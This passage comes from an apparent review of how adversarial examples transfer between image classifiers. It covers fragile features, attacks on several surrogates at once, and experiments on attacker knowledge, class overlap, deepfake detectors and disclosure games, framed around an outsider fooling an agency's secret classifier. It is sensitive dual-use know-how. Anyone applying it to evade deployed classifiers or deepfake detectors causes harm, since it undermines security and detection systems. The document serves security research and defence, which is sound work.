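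Defenders can also use shared directions. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing* (2024) proves that two models with positive alignment share at least one sensitive direction. Its method moves an image the opposite way along that direction before any attack.

For some tasks, an attacker doesn't need a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues averaged pictures of 3s and pictures of 7s, then shifted each digit in the direction from its own average to the other. A person could still read the digits, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. On Android malware, the same idea cut a neural network's accuracy to 72% by changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average. An outsider could try this with only her own labelled examples, if her class averages resemble the agency's.

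Transfer can fail, however, even between two accurate models that are both easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, adversarial examples transferred between the models more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s, so the sign of their product identified the digit. The quadratic model learned to use this product, but the linear model could not, because neither pixel is informative by itself.

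Both models were still fragile. Flipping the sign of one central pixel is enough to reverse the product, and an attack of this kind fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one. The standard attack on the linear model did not fool the quadratic one, and an attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both. The dataset was artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves the same way.

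### Fragile features

Geometry describes what happens when two models have similar gradients, but it doesn't explain why models that different people train separately should end up with them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

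E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is fragile (their term is "non-robust"). The outline of a lorry would be a robust feature, while a faint texture that happens to accompany lorries would be fragile, because changing each pixel by a few steps could erase it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use both kinds. Two models that learn from similar pictures will probably pick up many of the same fragile features, and a change that erases or imitates those features will fool both models.

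Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain real information about the classes. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, then stored it with the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They did this for a whole training set, trained a new model on it, and tested that model on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures. If adversarial changes were just noise, the new model should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

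With wrong labels chosen at random, the new model scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for a model trained normally. Visible features might account for a little of that score, so a harder version of the experiment used one fixed wrong label for each class. The visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, and the model still scored 43.7%.

They connected this to transfer by training five architectures on the mislabelled pictures. The architectures that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original classifier. The account predicts this, though five architectures is a small sample.

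Ilyas and colleagues conceded that adversarial examples could have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran had already built examples that fooled one model without exploiting fragile features, and a new model could not learn to classify ordinary pictures from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments. A new model trained on ordinary adversarial examples with random wrong labels classified real pictures with 62.0% accuracy. Training on examples built not to fool other copies of the attacked model gave 11.3%, barely better than guessing. Crawford and colleagues call this second kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of parameters.

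To find out how common the bugs are, they trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points. They checked whether each successful adversarial example changed the copies' average output about as much as a real change of class would. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the examples that fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 model had less than a tenth of that effect on the copies. At 8/255 the share was 0.2%. An attacker with a very small budget may therefore mostly find quirks of her own surrogate, while at the budgets common in research nearly all her examples use features that the copies share. The copies had the same architecture and training data as the attacked model, though, so this shows transfer between very similar models.

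The bugs were also unstable. When Crawford and colleagues slightly shifted, rotated or recoloured the pictures, about 86% of the bugs went back to their original label, while about 95% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. This may be why randomly resizing the picture during an attack improves transfer, since it would filter out changes that work only by accident.

Another of Ilyas and colleagues' results has held up less well. They rebuilt a training set to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained model uses, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a model kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained model kept 61.6%. They found that the new model had gone back to using fragile features, and concluded that features depend on how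 a model processes its input as well as on the dataset. Two models trained on the same images can therefore be vulnerable to different attacks.

Li, Wang and colleagues raised a different objection in 2023. As *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises it, fragile features are shortcuts that help only when a model is trained on labels. If so, attacks should transfer less well between a model trained on labels and one that learned mainly from unlabelled pictures. *Natural Jammers* adds that fragile features can mislead ordinary models even on unaltered photographs, so they are not always useful.

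Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that robust and fragile features are entangled, and used this entanglement to make targeted adversarial examples that transfer well. This work makes transfer harder to predict from the training data alone, but it does not refute the claim that shared fragile features cause much of the transfer between similar models.

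### Attacking several surrogates at once

An outsider can rely less on the quirks of one surrogate by using several. In the linear example, suppose she finds a second surrogate with weights (−0.3, −1.6, −0.9). It has the wrong sign for the first number, and an attack on it alone lowers the target's score by only 0.11. An attack on the first surrogate, which has the wrong sign for the third number, lowered the score by 0.19. If she adds the two sets of weights, all three signs are right and she gets the full white-box effect of 0.27, because each surrogate's correct weight outweighs the other's wrong one.

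The same reasoning shows where the gain runs out. Suppose she has n surrogates whose gradients have equal length, that any two of them have a cosine of c with each other, and that each has a cosine of ρ with the target. The average of their gradients then has this alignment with the target:

ρ / √( (1 + (n − 1)c) / n )

If ρ and c are both 0.1, one surrogate gives an alignment of 0.10, four give about 0.18 and ten give about 0.23. However many surrogates the attacker adds, the alignment can't exceed ρ/√c, or about 0.32 here. If the closed model is less like the public ones and ρ is only 0.02, the limit drops to about 0.06. Ten similar surrogates therefore help less than ten varied ones, and adding public models can't fully make up for a target that is unlike any of them. The formula covers a single step and assumes that every pair is equally similar, so the numbers are only illustrative.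 Attacking several surrogates also takes more computing, as Gu and colleagues note.

### A target trained on secret data

Suppose the agency trained its classifier on secret photographs from a commercial satellite, much like those in public collections. On the fragile-features account, keeping the files secret would do little to prevent transfer, because an outsider's pictures from a similar source would contain the same fragile features. The work on shared directions also gives reason to expect transfer, since models that solve the same task on similar data tend to have similar decision boundaries.

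If the secret pictures come from a sensor with no public counterpart, attacks should transfer less well. The agency's model may rely on signals that are missing from the outsider's data, as the quadratic model relied on its two central pixels, and attacks on a public surrogate would leave those signals intact. Alignment would be low, and smoothness would then limit the damage at small perturbation budgets. The model could still be just as fragile to anyone who has data from the same sensor. If the agency started from a public base model, some of that model's fragile features may have survived the fine-tuning.

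According to the alignment account, the secrecy of the data matters only to the extent that it changes the model's gradients. The agency can make those gradients smaller without knowing anything about the outsider's surrogate, which is useful because it can't find out which one she has. Testing the predictions about data requires experiments that vary how much the two models' data and labels overlap.

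No theory of transfer guarantees that an attack will work on a model the attacker has never seen. Demontis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure alignment directly without access to the target. Tramèr and colleagues' theorem about class averages comes closest to a guarantee, but it covers only models that meet certain conditions, and it guarantees only that the attack will fool them with a probability above zero. A model can even have adversarial examples that no realistic attacker can find. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) describes earlier work that used digital signatures to build classifiers that only an attacker with unlimited computing power could fool.

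*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) makes the same point about existing transfer attacks and offers a method that has a guarantee, under some assumptions about the surrogate. The method trains a surrogate on the target's outputs, then tests an adversarial example on the target. If the example fails, the method adds the target's output to the training data and searches a smaller region. Every round requires querying the target, so an outsider who cannot query the agency's model cannot use this method.

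## Experiments varying the attacker's knowledge of data, architecture and labels

Several research teams have tested how much secrecy about a model's data, architecture and labels protects it. They train the target model themselves, withhold some of this information from a simulated attacker, and measure how much less damage the attack does.

### Five levels of knowledge

The simplest of these experiments is in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues. RAND is an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. The researchers trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, and it labelled 73% of clean pictures correctly. They attacked it with the one-step fast gradient sign method, using 10,000 pictures that were not in its training data, and repeated the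 attack for five attackers with different knowledge. When an attacker lacked a fact, they assumed she guessed it wrongly.

| What the attacker knew | Target's accuracy under attack | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

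The target model's accuracy differed by only ten percentage points between the attacker who knew everything and the one who knew nothing. Even the attacker who knew nothing reduced it to little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues judged that either result would be enough to disrupt a military user.

The rows in between show roughly how much hiding each fact protects the target. If the attacker knows the architecture, hiding the training data raises the target's accuracy under attack from 10% to 15%. If the attacker has the data, hiding the architecture raises it from 10% to 16%. Hiding the remaining fact as well adds only two or three points. These figures suggest that the data and the architecture are about equally worth hiding. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless advise the US Department of Defense to give priority to the parameters and the training data, though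 they concede in a note that the details they tested gave the attacker only a minor advantage.

They suspected that the ignorant attacker did well because CIFAR-10 is very uniform, so anyone who trains on it gets a similar model. To check, they heavily blurred the pictures used to train that attacker's surrogate, imitating a sensor or resolution different from the target's. The target's accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%. They conclude that attacks weaken as the attacker's data becomes less like the target's, but a single difference of two percentage points is weak evidence. Heavy blurring should also remove much of the fine texture that the fragile-features account blames for transfer, so if that account is right, the effect should have been larger.

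A large perturbation budget could explain why the attacker's knowledge made so little difference. Zhang and colleagues do not state their budget, and a large one would make up for a poorly aligned surrogate. Knowledge might matter much more at a budget that left the target with, say, half its accuracy. The report also includes no test with random noise of equal size.

All of these figures come from experiments with one small network. A note says it has three layers and was chosen because the team had to train many models quickly. The main text gives the target 64 hidden layers and the wrongly guessed surrogate 32, which probably refers to the number of filters in a layer. If so, the surrogate was a narrower network of the same kind, and the experiment barely tests an attacker who picks an entirely different design. The team reports no repeated training runs. With 10,000 test pictures, the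 choice of pictures would move an accuracy of 15% by less than a point either way, but retraining the networks from other random starting points could easily move it by more. The one-point difference between knowing only the data and knowing only the architecture may therefore be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the department repeat the experiments on the models it actually uses.

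### Spare models and shuffled pixels

Two defences were tested on the same network. The first is for an owner worried that the model's parameters will be stolen. The owner divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, deploys one and keeps the others in reserve. After a theft, the owner switches to a reserve model, so the stolen model is only a surrogate for the one in use.

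Splitting the training data among several models leaves each with less to learn from. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on a third of the data each and tested them against the attacker who knew neither data nor architecture. The three models kept 10 to 12% accuracy, while a single model trained on all the data kept 18%. The split therefore gives weaker protection against ordinary transfer attacks, even if no theft occurs. After a theft, the single model's accuracy would have fallen to 8%, so switching to a spare would gain only a few points. This gain is uncertain, because a thief would attack the spare using the stolen model, and the test did not include that attack. Zhang and colleagues would consider the method only where theft is very likely.

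The second defence rearranges the pixels of each picture in a fixed secret order before the model sees it. An attacker who doesn't know the order computes changes for the wrong arrangement. Zhang and colleagues report that attacks became much less effective however much the attacker knew about the model, though they give no figure. However, the model's accuracy fell by 20%, because networks of this type look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling separates. Accuracy would also suffer on pictures that nobody has tampered with, which are the great majority. The team did not test what happens once the attacker learns of the shuffling, leaving that to later work.

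### Sharing some classes and some pictures

Zhang and colleagues' attacker always knew which ten labels the target used, but an outsider attacking a closed model often would not. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge patients' pain from their faces. Someone seeking drugs would have a reason to fool the model. He couldn't query it, but he could collect pictures of faces in pain and train a surrogate. His labels would probably differ from the hospital's, though, because medicine has many competing pain scales. Antivirus companies likewise sort malware into families that don't match one another's.

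An attack can fail when the surrogate and the target model have different labels. Suppose the outsider's surrogate has labels for lorries, buses and tanks, and the easiest way to make it mislabel a lorry is to push the picture towards "bus". If the agency's classifier has no label for buses, it may still label the changed picture "lorry".

Richards and colleagues varied both the share of classes that the surrogate and target had in common and the share of training images they had in common within those classes. In the main experiments, they trained each model on half of a dataset's classes with a fixed number of images, so the number of labels and the amount of data stayed constant as the overlap changed. For example, two CIFAR-100 models were each trained on 50 classes, and the two sets could be identical or share only a couple of classes. The image overlap ranged from 0% to 100% in steps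 of 25 points. For each combination, they trained both models from scratch five times, always giving them the same architecture. They attacked the surrogate with PGD for up to 1,000 steps and recorded the accuracy drop on new images from the shared classes.

The table gives the correlation between each kind of overlap and the accuracy drop. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, 0 means no linear trend, and a negative value means that more overlap tended to come with a smaller drop.

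| Picture collection | Shared classes | Shared pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing, 10 classes) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (larger photographs, 100 classes) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Two of the eight values have the opposite sign from the one expected. On CIFAR-10, the attack did more damage when the models shared no pictures than when they shared all of them. On CIFAR-100, it did more damage when they shared fewer classes. Even where the overall trend was as expected, the damage did not change steadily. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack cut accuracy by 35 points when the models shared half their classes and 75% of the pictures in them, more than at any neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues say they have no theory to explain this.

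The training schedules may explain the split in the last column. The two collections with a strong effect of shared pictures are also the two on which the team trained for 200 passes through the data, compared with 10 on Fashion-MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. A network that sees the same pictures 200 times has more opportunity to fit their peculiarities, and two networks that did so on the same pictures may share more of them. This is only a guess, because the collections also differ in size, number of classes and network, but a small experiment could settle it.

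Results also varied from one training run to the next, most of all when the models shared few classes. Some of this variation comes from the design. When the models share two classes, the score depends on images from just those two, and a random draw can produce an easy pair or a hard one. The variation matters to an attacker as much as the average does. Richards and colleagues imagine an attacker who needs a minimum success rate and has a single attempt, because a failure would alert the defender, so this attacker has to plan for a bad draw. An agency that keeps its label list secret therefore gains some deterrence, but only against attackers who would be put off by the chance of failure.

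### How large a change was 0.3?

Richards and colleagues set ε to 0.3 with steps of 0.01, but they don't state the scale of the inputs, which determines how large a perturbation that ε allows.

| If the pixel values ran over | ε = 0.3 allows each pixel to move by about |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 77 of 255 steps |
| −1 to 1 | 38 of 255 steps |
| Standardised values (each colour divided by its typical spread) | 19 of 255 steps |

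The last row assumes a spread of about a quarter of the full range, which is typical for colour photographs. On all of these scales, the budget is well above the 8 steps common in research on colour pictures, and on the first it is nearly ten times as large. A budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is ordinary for handwritten digits, where a reader can ignore a grey haze on the blank background, but it leaves heavy, visible noise on a photograph.

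The experiment also lacks a comparison with random noise, so an unknown part of each accuracy drop may be degradation that any noise would cause, regardless of what the two models shared. That would obscure any real effect of overlap and could contribute to the erratic pattern. The figures are therefore better evidence that overlap does not neatly predict success than of how much an attacker would achieve with a faint change.

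### When adversarial training made things worse

Richards and colleagues also repeated every combination of overlaps on Mini-ImageNet after hardening both the surrogate and the target with a fast one-step form of adversarial training. The hardened targets were generally less accurate under attack than the ordinary ones, by as much as 5.9 points. The loss was smallest when the two models shared everything, which is how most researchers test the defence, and it grew as the models had fewer classes in common. The proportion of shared pictures made almost no difference.

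They suggest that adversarial training can overfit, so that the target learns to resist the changes that arise from its own classes and data but not the different ones produced by a surrogate that learned other classes. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The team hardened the surrogate along with the target, so the lower accuracy under attack could come partly from a better surrogate. They also don't report the perturbation budget they used in the hardening, and a model trained to resist small changes wouldn't be expected to resist much larger ones. Their claim that adversarial training can raise the attacker's success also needs qualifying. Attacks generally reduced the hardened models' accuracy by less, because these models were less accurate on clean pictures to begin with. But their accuracy under attack, which is what an owner cares about, was lower.

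Research on deepfake detectors gives some independent support. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors of manipulated faces at the defence company Thales. When the attacked faces came from the same collection as the training data, adversarial training with one-step attacks cut the error rate under transferred attacks from 69% to 37%. When the faces came from another collection, it raised the error rate from 56% to 66%. Adversarial training with PGD examples from several surrogates avoided this harm but only cut the rate from 56% to 54%. The benefit of adversarial training therefore seems to depend on the defender roughly foreseeing what kind of pictures the detector will receive.

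### Masking classes to get a steadier estimate

To remove the uncertainty about labels, Richards and colleagues changed the attack so that at every step it hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, works out a change against those that remain, repeats this 100 times, and averages the results. In the lorry example, "bus" is sometimes hidden, so the attack has to find a change that also works against the other wrong labels. Each step takes about 100 times as much computing, and they ran this version for 250 steps, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary attack. They checked that the ordinary attack did no better at 1,000 steps than at 250.

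With masking, the number of shared classes almost stopped mattering on both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and the damage rose steadily with the proportion of shared images. A smaller check on the full ImageNet, with 2, 50 and 100 shared classes, showed the same general trend. The team ran each setting only once because it estimated that a full study with repeats would take about 40,000 GPU hours.

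The steadier pattern lets either side test one pair of models instead of every combination, which saves at least 95% of the work. The tester trains two models that share few classes and no pictures, runs the masked attack between them, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the attack would achieve with more overlap. An outsider can do this without access to the agency's model by training a second model to stand in for it.

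For the agency, however, a lower bound on the attacker's success is a minimum level of risk, and an attacker who shares more with the target may do much better. The bound is also not mathematically proven, since it rests on a pattern seen in a few collections of everyday photographs. It assumes that the attacker has matched the target's architecture. Richards and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that many people reuse a few well-known networks, but they did not test what happens when the architectures differ.

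### Sixty deepfake detectors

A September 2026 study separates the effect of a shared architecture from that of shared data on a much larger scale. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors that sort pictures of faces into real and manipulated. With two labels that every model shares, label mismatch cannot interfere. The 60 cover every combination of three choices:

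- one of six network designs, three of them convolutional networks and three transformers (a newer type that relates all parts of a picture to one another);
- pretraining on either ImageNet or a large collection of faces for face recognition;
- final training on one of four kinds of fake (swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces) or on all four together.

They used each detector to make adversarial versions of 2,000 fakes, with a budget of 8/255, and tested them on the other 59. An attack succeeded if the other detector had flagged the original fake but accepted the altered version as real. The two attacks were AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong methods for testing robustness, and CW-EOT, which looks for a change that fools the surrogate by a clear margin and still works when the picture is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or made noisier.

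AutoAttack and CW-EOT both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the surrogate. Across the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5%. CW-EOT's advantage is consistent with the earlier finding that small shifts and rotations undo changes that exploit quirks of one set of parameters.

Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that differed only in the factor being tested, because two detectors with the same design may also share their training data, which would make a simple comparison of similar and dissimilar pairs misleading. To judge the effect of design, for instance, they held the pretraining and final training data of both surrogate and target fixed, and measured how much higher the success rate was when the two also had the same design. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

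| What surrogate and target had in common | Gain with AutoAttack | Gain with CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The same network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| The same kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| The same fakes in final training | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Both convolutional or both transformers, but different designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight gains are statistically significant, but their ranking by size depends on the attack. Against AutoAttack, hiding the architecture would help an agency most and hiding the training data would help little, while roughly the opposite is true for CW-EOT. An agency can't plan for only one of these attacks, because an attacker can use both.

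Detectors with the same design and the same pretraining also started their final training from the same parameters. The structure of the comparison means this holds for 40 of the 90 matched sets behind the first row, so the effect of design includes some effect of a shared starting point. In the second row, most of the matched sets pair different designs, which cannot share parameters, so much of the 21-point gain must come from pretraining on the same large collection of pictures. This is an effect of data, but an agency may overlook it because the data belongs to somebody else.

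Overlap in training data did not guarantee transfer. Detectors trained on all four kinds of fake had also seen the edited faces, yet CW-EOT examples transferred between them and detectors trained only on edited faces just 13 to 14% of the time. The rate was 24 to 34% with detectors trained on only one of the other three kinds. No group of detectors stood out as better surrogates in general. Transformers were not reliably better than convolutional networks, and neither kind of pretraining was reliably better than the other. An outside attacker therefore gains most from a surrogate that resembles the target, and no design is a safe choice for one who knows nothing about the target.

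### One surrogate or sixty copies

The averages describe an outsider who picks one surrogate at random. Mamede and colleagues also calculated the best case for the attacker, which they call an oracle. It counts a fake as successful if any adversarial version of it, from any eligible surrogate and either attack, gets past the target. To imitate a target with a secret design and secret data, they excluded every surrogate with the target's design and every surrogate whose final training included all of the target's fakes. The average success rate was 64.5% with these exclusions and 96.4% without them.

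For a target trained on one kind of fake, 30 surrogates remain after the exclusions, and each makes one version of a picture per attack. With two attacks, the 64.5% therefore describes an attacker with 60 altered copies of the same picture. Someone uploading fakes to a website might well be able to send all 60, but an outsider with one chance to get an altered photograph in front of an agency's classifier must pick one copy without knowing which would work. Her chance of success is somewhere between the single-surrogate average and the oracle, depending on how well she chooses and how often she can try. Mamede and colleagues state that the oracle is an upper limit for attackers without feedback from the target. The exclusions also left in surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, and shared pretraining had one of the two largest effects under CW-EOT.

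The study trained each detector once. Its confidence intervals show how the results would shift if one of the 60 detectors were missing, but they don't include random variation between training runs, which was considerable in Richards and colleagues' experiment. Averaging over many pairs should cancel much of that variation, and the order of the main effects stayed the same when the team dropped any one design or any one kind of training data. The variation could most affect the three-point effect of shared fakes under AutoAttack.

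All the detectors also learned from the same real faces, and the team set every detector's decision threshold using a mixture of all four kinds of fake. "Different data" therefore means different fakes but the same real faces. The 19-point effect could be larger for an agency whose real pictures are private as well. Many of the detectors were also poor at spotting kinds of fake they had not been trained on. Tested on all kinds of fake, they scored 75% on average on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A detector that only narrowly flags an unfamiliar fake is easy to fool, so the success rates may overstate the danger to an accurate classifier.

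### Data from a different source

In all of these experiments, the attacker's separate data came from the same collection as the target's. Serrano and colleagues also attacked pictures from a second collection, but their surrogate and target had both trained on the first. Their PGD examples transferred between different detectors 90% of the time on faces from the first collection and 67% on faces from the second. This test measures transfer on unfamiliar pictures, but not transfer by an attacker who lacks the target's kind of training data.

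*Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, by Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), simulates a company and an attacker who each gather their own pictures for the same task. The researchers collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing for each of three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They removed duplicates and errors by hand, kept 10,000 pictures per set, and adapted three well-known networks to each set. They repeated this with four different balances between the two classes, which gave 72 models, and attacked each model with adversarial examples made using the others.

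Alecci and colleagues report that using a different source of data noticeably reduced the success of attacks, and that using a different architecture reduced it more. Attacks did much better whenever the surrogate and target had the same design, even when their images came from different search engines, and almost failed when the designs differed. This gap is wider than any in Zhang and colleagues' results, where the attacker's wrong guess was probably closely related to the right design. However, Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, so two models of the same design probably started from the same public parameters. The effect they attribute to architecture may be largely due to a shared base model.

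The sets may also overlap, because the two search engines index much of the same web, and removing duplicates within each set doesn't stop a picture from appearing in both. The changes to the pictures were also large by the usual standards, up to 0.3 of the full range, which makes the near-failure across designs more striking.

The other experiments did not consider the attacker's knowledge of class balance. When the target was trained on four times as many pictures of one class as of the other, attacks from every surrogate easily made it mistake the rare class for the common one, but the reverse was very hard. This is a problem for an agency whose classifier looks for something rare, such as a missile launcher among thousands of lorries, because an attacker hiding the launcher needs the classifier to make the easier mistake. The agency can reduce the problem by balancing the training set,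 whatever it decides about secrecy.

### Why secret data protects less than one expects

Zhang and colleagues, Richards and colleagues, and Mamede and colleagues used different networks, attacks and budgets, and all found that attackers without the target's training pictures could still do damage. How much it helped to hide the pictures varied. In the first experiment it depended on whether the attacker knew the architecture, in the second on the collection of pictures, and in the third on the method of attack. In one case in the second experiment, attacks did more damage when the pictures were hidden. An agency can't assume that secrecy reduces damage by a fixed amount, because the attacker controls some of the conditions that determine the reduction.

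Part of the reason is how experiments have defined "secret" data. Splitting one collection in two separates the files, but both halves share the same cameras, photographers' habits and labelling rules, which Suya and colleagues count as complete resemblance. The experiments therefore mostly measure how much hiding the files helps. They provide little evidence about an agency whose images come from a sensor with no public counterpart, and the blurred images in the RAND experiment only crudely imitate that case.

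Half of the deepfake detectors began with a network pretrained on ImageNet. An agency that builds its model this way keeps only the last stage of training secret.

Secret data can also be scarce, and training on less data can make a model easier to attack. The spare models in the RAND experiment, each trained on a third of the data, were easier to fool than the model trained on all of it. Alecci and colleagues noticed that attacks transferred best on the task where their models were least accurate and worst on the task where accuracy was nearly perfect. An agency that replaces a large public dataset with a small private one may lose more from having a weaker model than it gains from secrecy. It can check this before deciding by training a model on each dataset and attacking both from the same public surrogates.

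## Experiments varying how the two models are trained

In most of the experiments on data and architecture, the researchers trained the surrogate and the target by the same method. In practice the methods may differ, because an agency can harden its model with adversarial training, and an outsider can choose how to train her surrogate, or which public model to download, without any information about the target.

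### Matching the target's training

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) made the largest comparison in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They collected 181 image classifiers that other people had trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Some were undefended, and the defended ones came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models that resist adversarial examples. They used 18 models as surrogates and the other 163 as targets, and ran nine attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Using every defended model as a surrogate was not feasible, so they ranked the defended models by accuracy under a strong white-box attack and chose the worst, the median and the best for each dataset.

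The table gives the target's average accuracy drop over the nine attacks, in percentage points.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended, least robust | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Defended, median | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Defended, most robust | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

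An attacker does best with an undefended surrogate against an undefended target and a defended surrogate against a defended one. A wrong guess loses many more points when the target is undefended. On CIFAR-10, using the median defended surrogate against undefended targets loses about 50 of a possible 71 points, while using an undefended surrogate against defended targets loses 6.5 of a possible 9.

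*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, also found that attacks transfer better between models with the same kind of training. It attributes this to the models relying on similar spatial frequencies (levels of coarse or fine detail in the picture).

The exact robustness of a defended surrogate seems to matter little. Fenaux and colleagues took ten more defended CIFAR-10 models, one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack all the other defended models. Attacks from more robust surrogates did not transfer consistently better or worse. An outsider who expects a defended target can therefore use almost any defended model she finds as a surrogate.

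One attack, LGV, is a partial exception to the matching rule. It trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate (the size of the steps that training takes) and attacks the versions this produces. On CIFAR-10, LGV cut the accuracy of undefended targets by 86 points even when it started from the median defended surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this extra round of ordinary training removes the surrogate's robustness. If so, an outsider who has only a defended model can convert it into an undefended one.

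### How earlier tests understated the risk

Researchers who propose new transfer attacks have usually tested them only with undefended surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, the best of the nine attacks from undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by 4.61 points. With a defended surrogate, the best attack lowered it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the drop grew from 3.67 to about 8 points, which Fenaux and colleagues report as a factor of 2.15.

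*RobustBlack* found the same pattern on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. The LGV attack fooled undefended targets 87.39% of the time but a model trained with a 2020 form of adversarial training only 2.17% of the time. Switching to defended surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets.

The factor of 3.73 is large partly because the starting figure is small. A defended CIFAR-10 model under the most damaging attack still labels about 70% of pictures correctly, while an undefended one under LGV labels fewer than 2% correctly, so adversarial training is still worthwhile. But an agency would be wrong to treat a published success rate against defended models as its own risk without checking which surrogates the testers used.

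All of these surrogates and targets were trained on the same public datasets. Richards and colleagues found that adversarial training may help less, or even do harm, when the attacker's labels differ from the target's.

### A game about disclosure

If the attacker gains by matching the defender's choice, the defender might gain by hiding it. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much. In their game, the defender chooses between running an undefended and a defended model, and the attacker chooses which kind of surrogate to use. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate on the attacked pictures, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. These are the payoffs on ImageNet, in percent, for VNI-FGSM, an attack that takes many gradient-sign steps and smooths the gradient.

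| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Surrogate defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose the defender keeps her choice secret and runs the undefended model with probability q. The attacker can expect these error rates:

undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

The attacker does better with a defended surrogate when q is small and with an undefended one when q is large. The defender's best q makes the two surrogates equally damaging, because at any other value the attacker could choose one that does more damage than it could at this q. Setting the two error rates equal gives q = 6.40/29.72, or 21.53%, and an error rate of 36.07%. By the same calculation, the attacker's best strategy is to use an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time.

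If the defender has to announce which model she runs, she chooses the defended one. The attacker gets 36.41% against it, compared with 58.16% if she announces the undefended model and the attacker matches it. Disclosure therefore raises the attacker's result by 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 points.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for all nine attacks on both datasets. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender lost 0.18 points from disclosure on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10, where the defender should always run a defended model.

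### What the 0.34 points measure

Fenaux and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that transparency can conflict with security. The calculation supports this, but the effect is small. When they attacked the same defended ImageNet models with VNI-FGSM, using the most robust surrogate instead of the median one changed the error rate from 36.41% to 36.05%. Choosing a different defended surrogate thus changes the result about as much as disclosure does.

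The defender's disadvantage also comes from having to announce a single model and keep to it. If she instead drew a model at random for each picture, using the undefended one 21.53% of the time, she could publish those odds and the attacker could still do no better than 36.07%. She would have to hide only the outcome of each draw. An agency that runs one fixed model has no draw to hide, so we can learn little about its position from the game.

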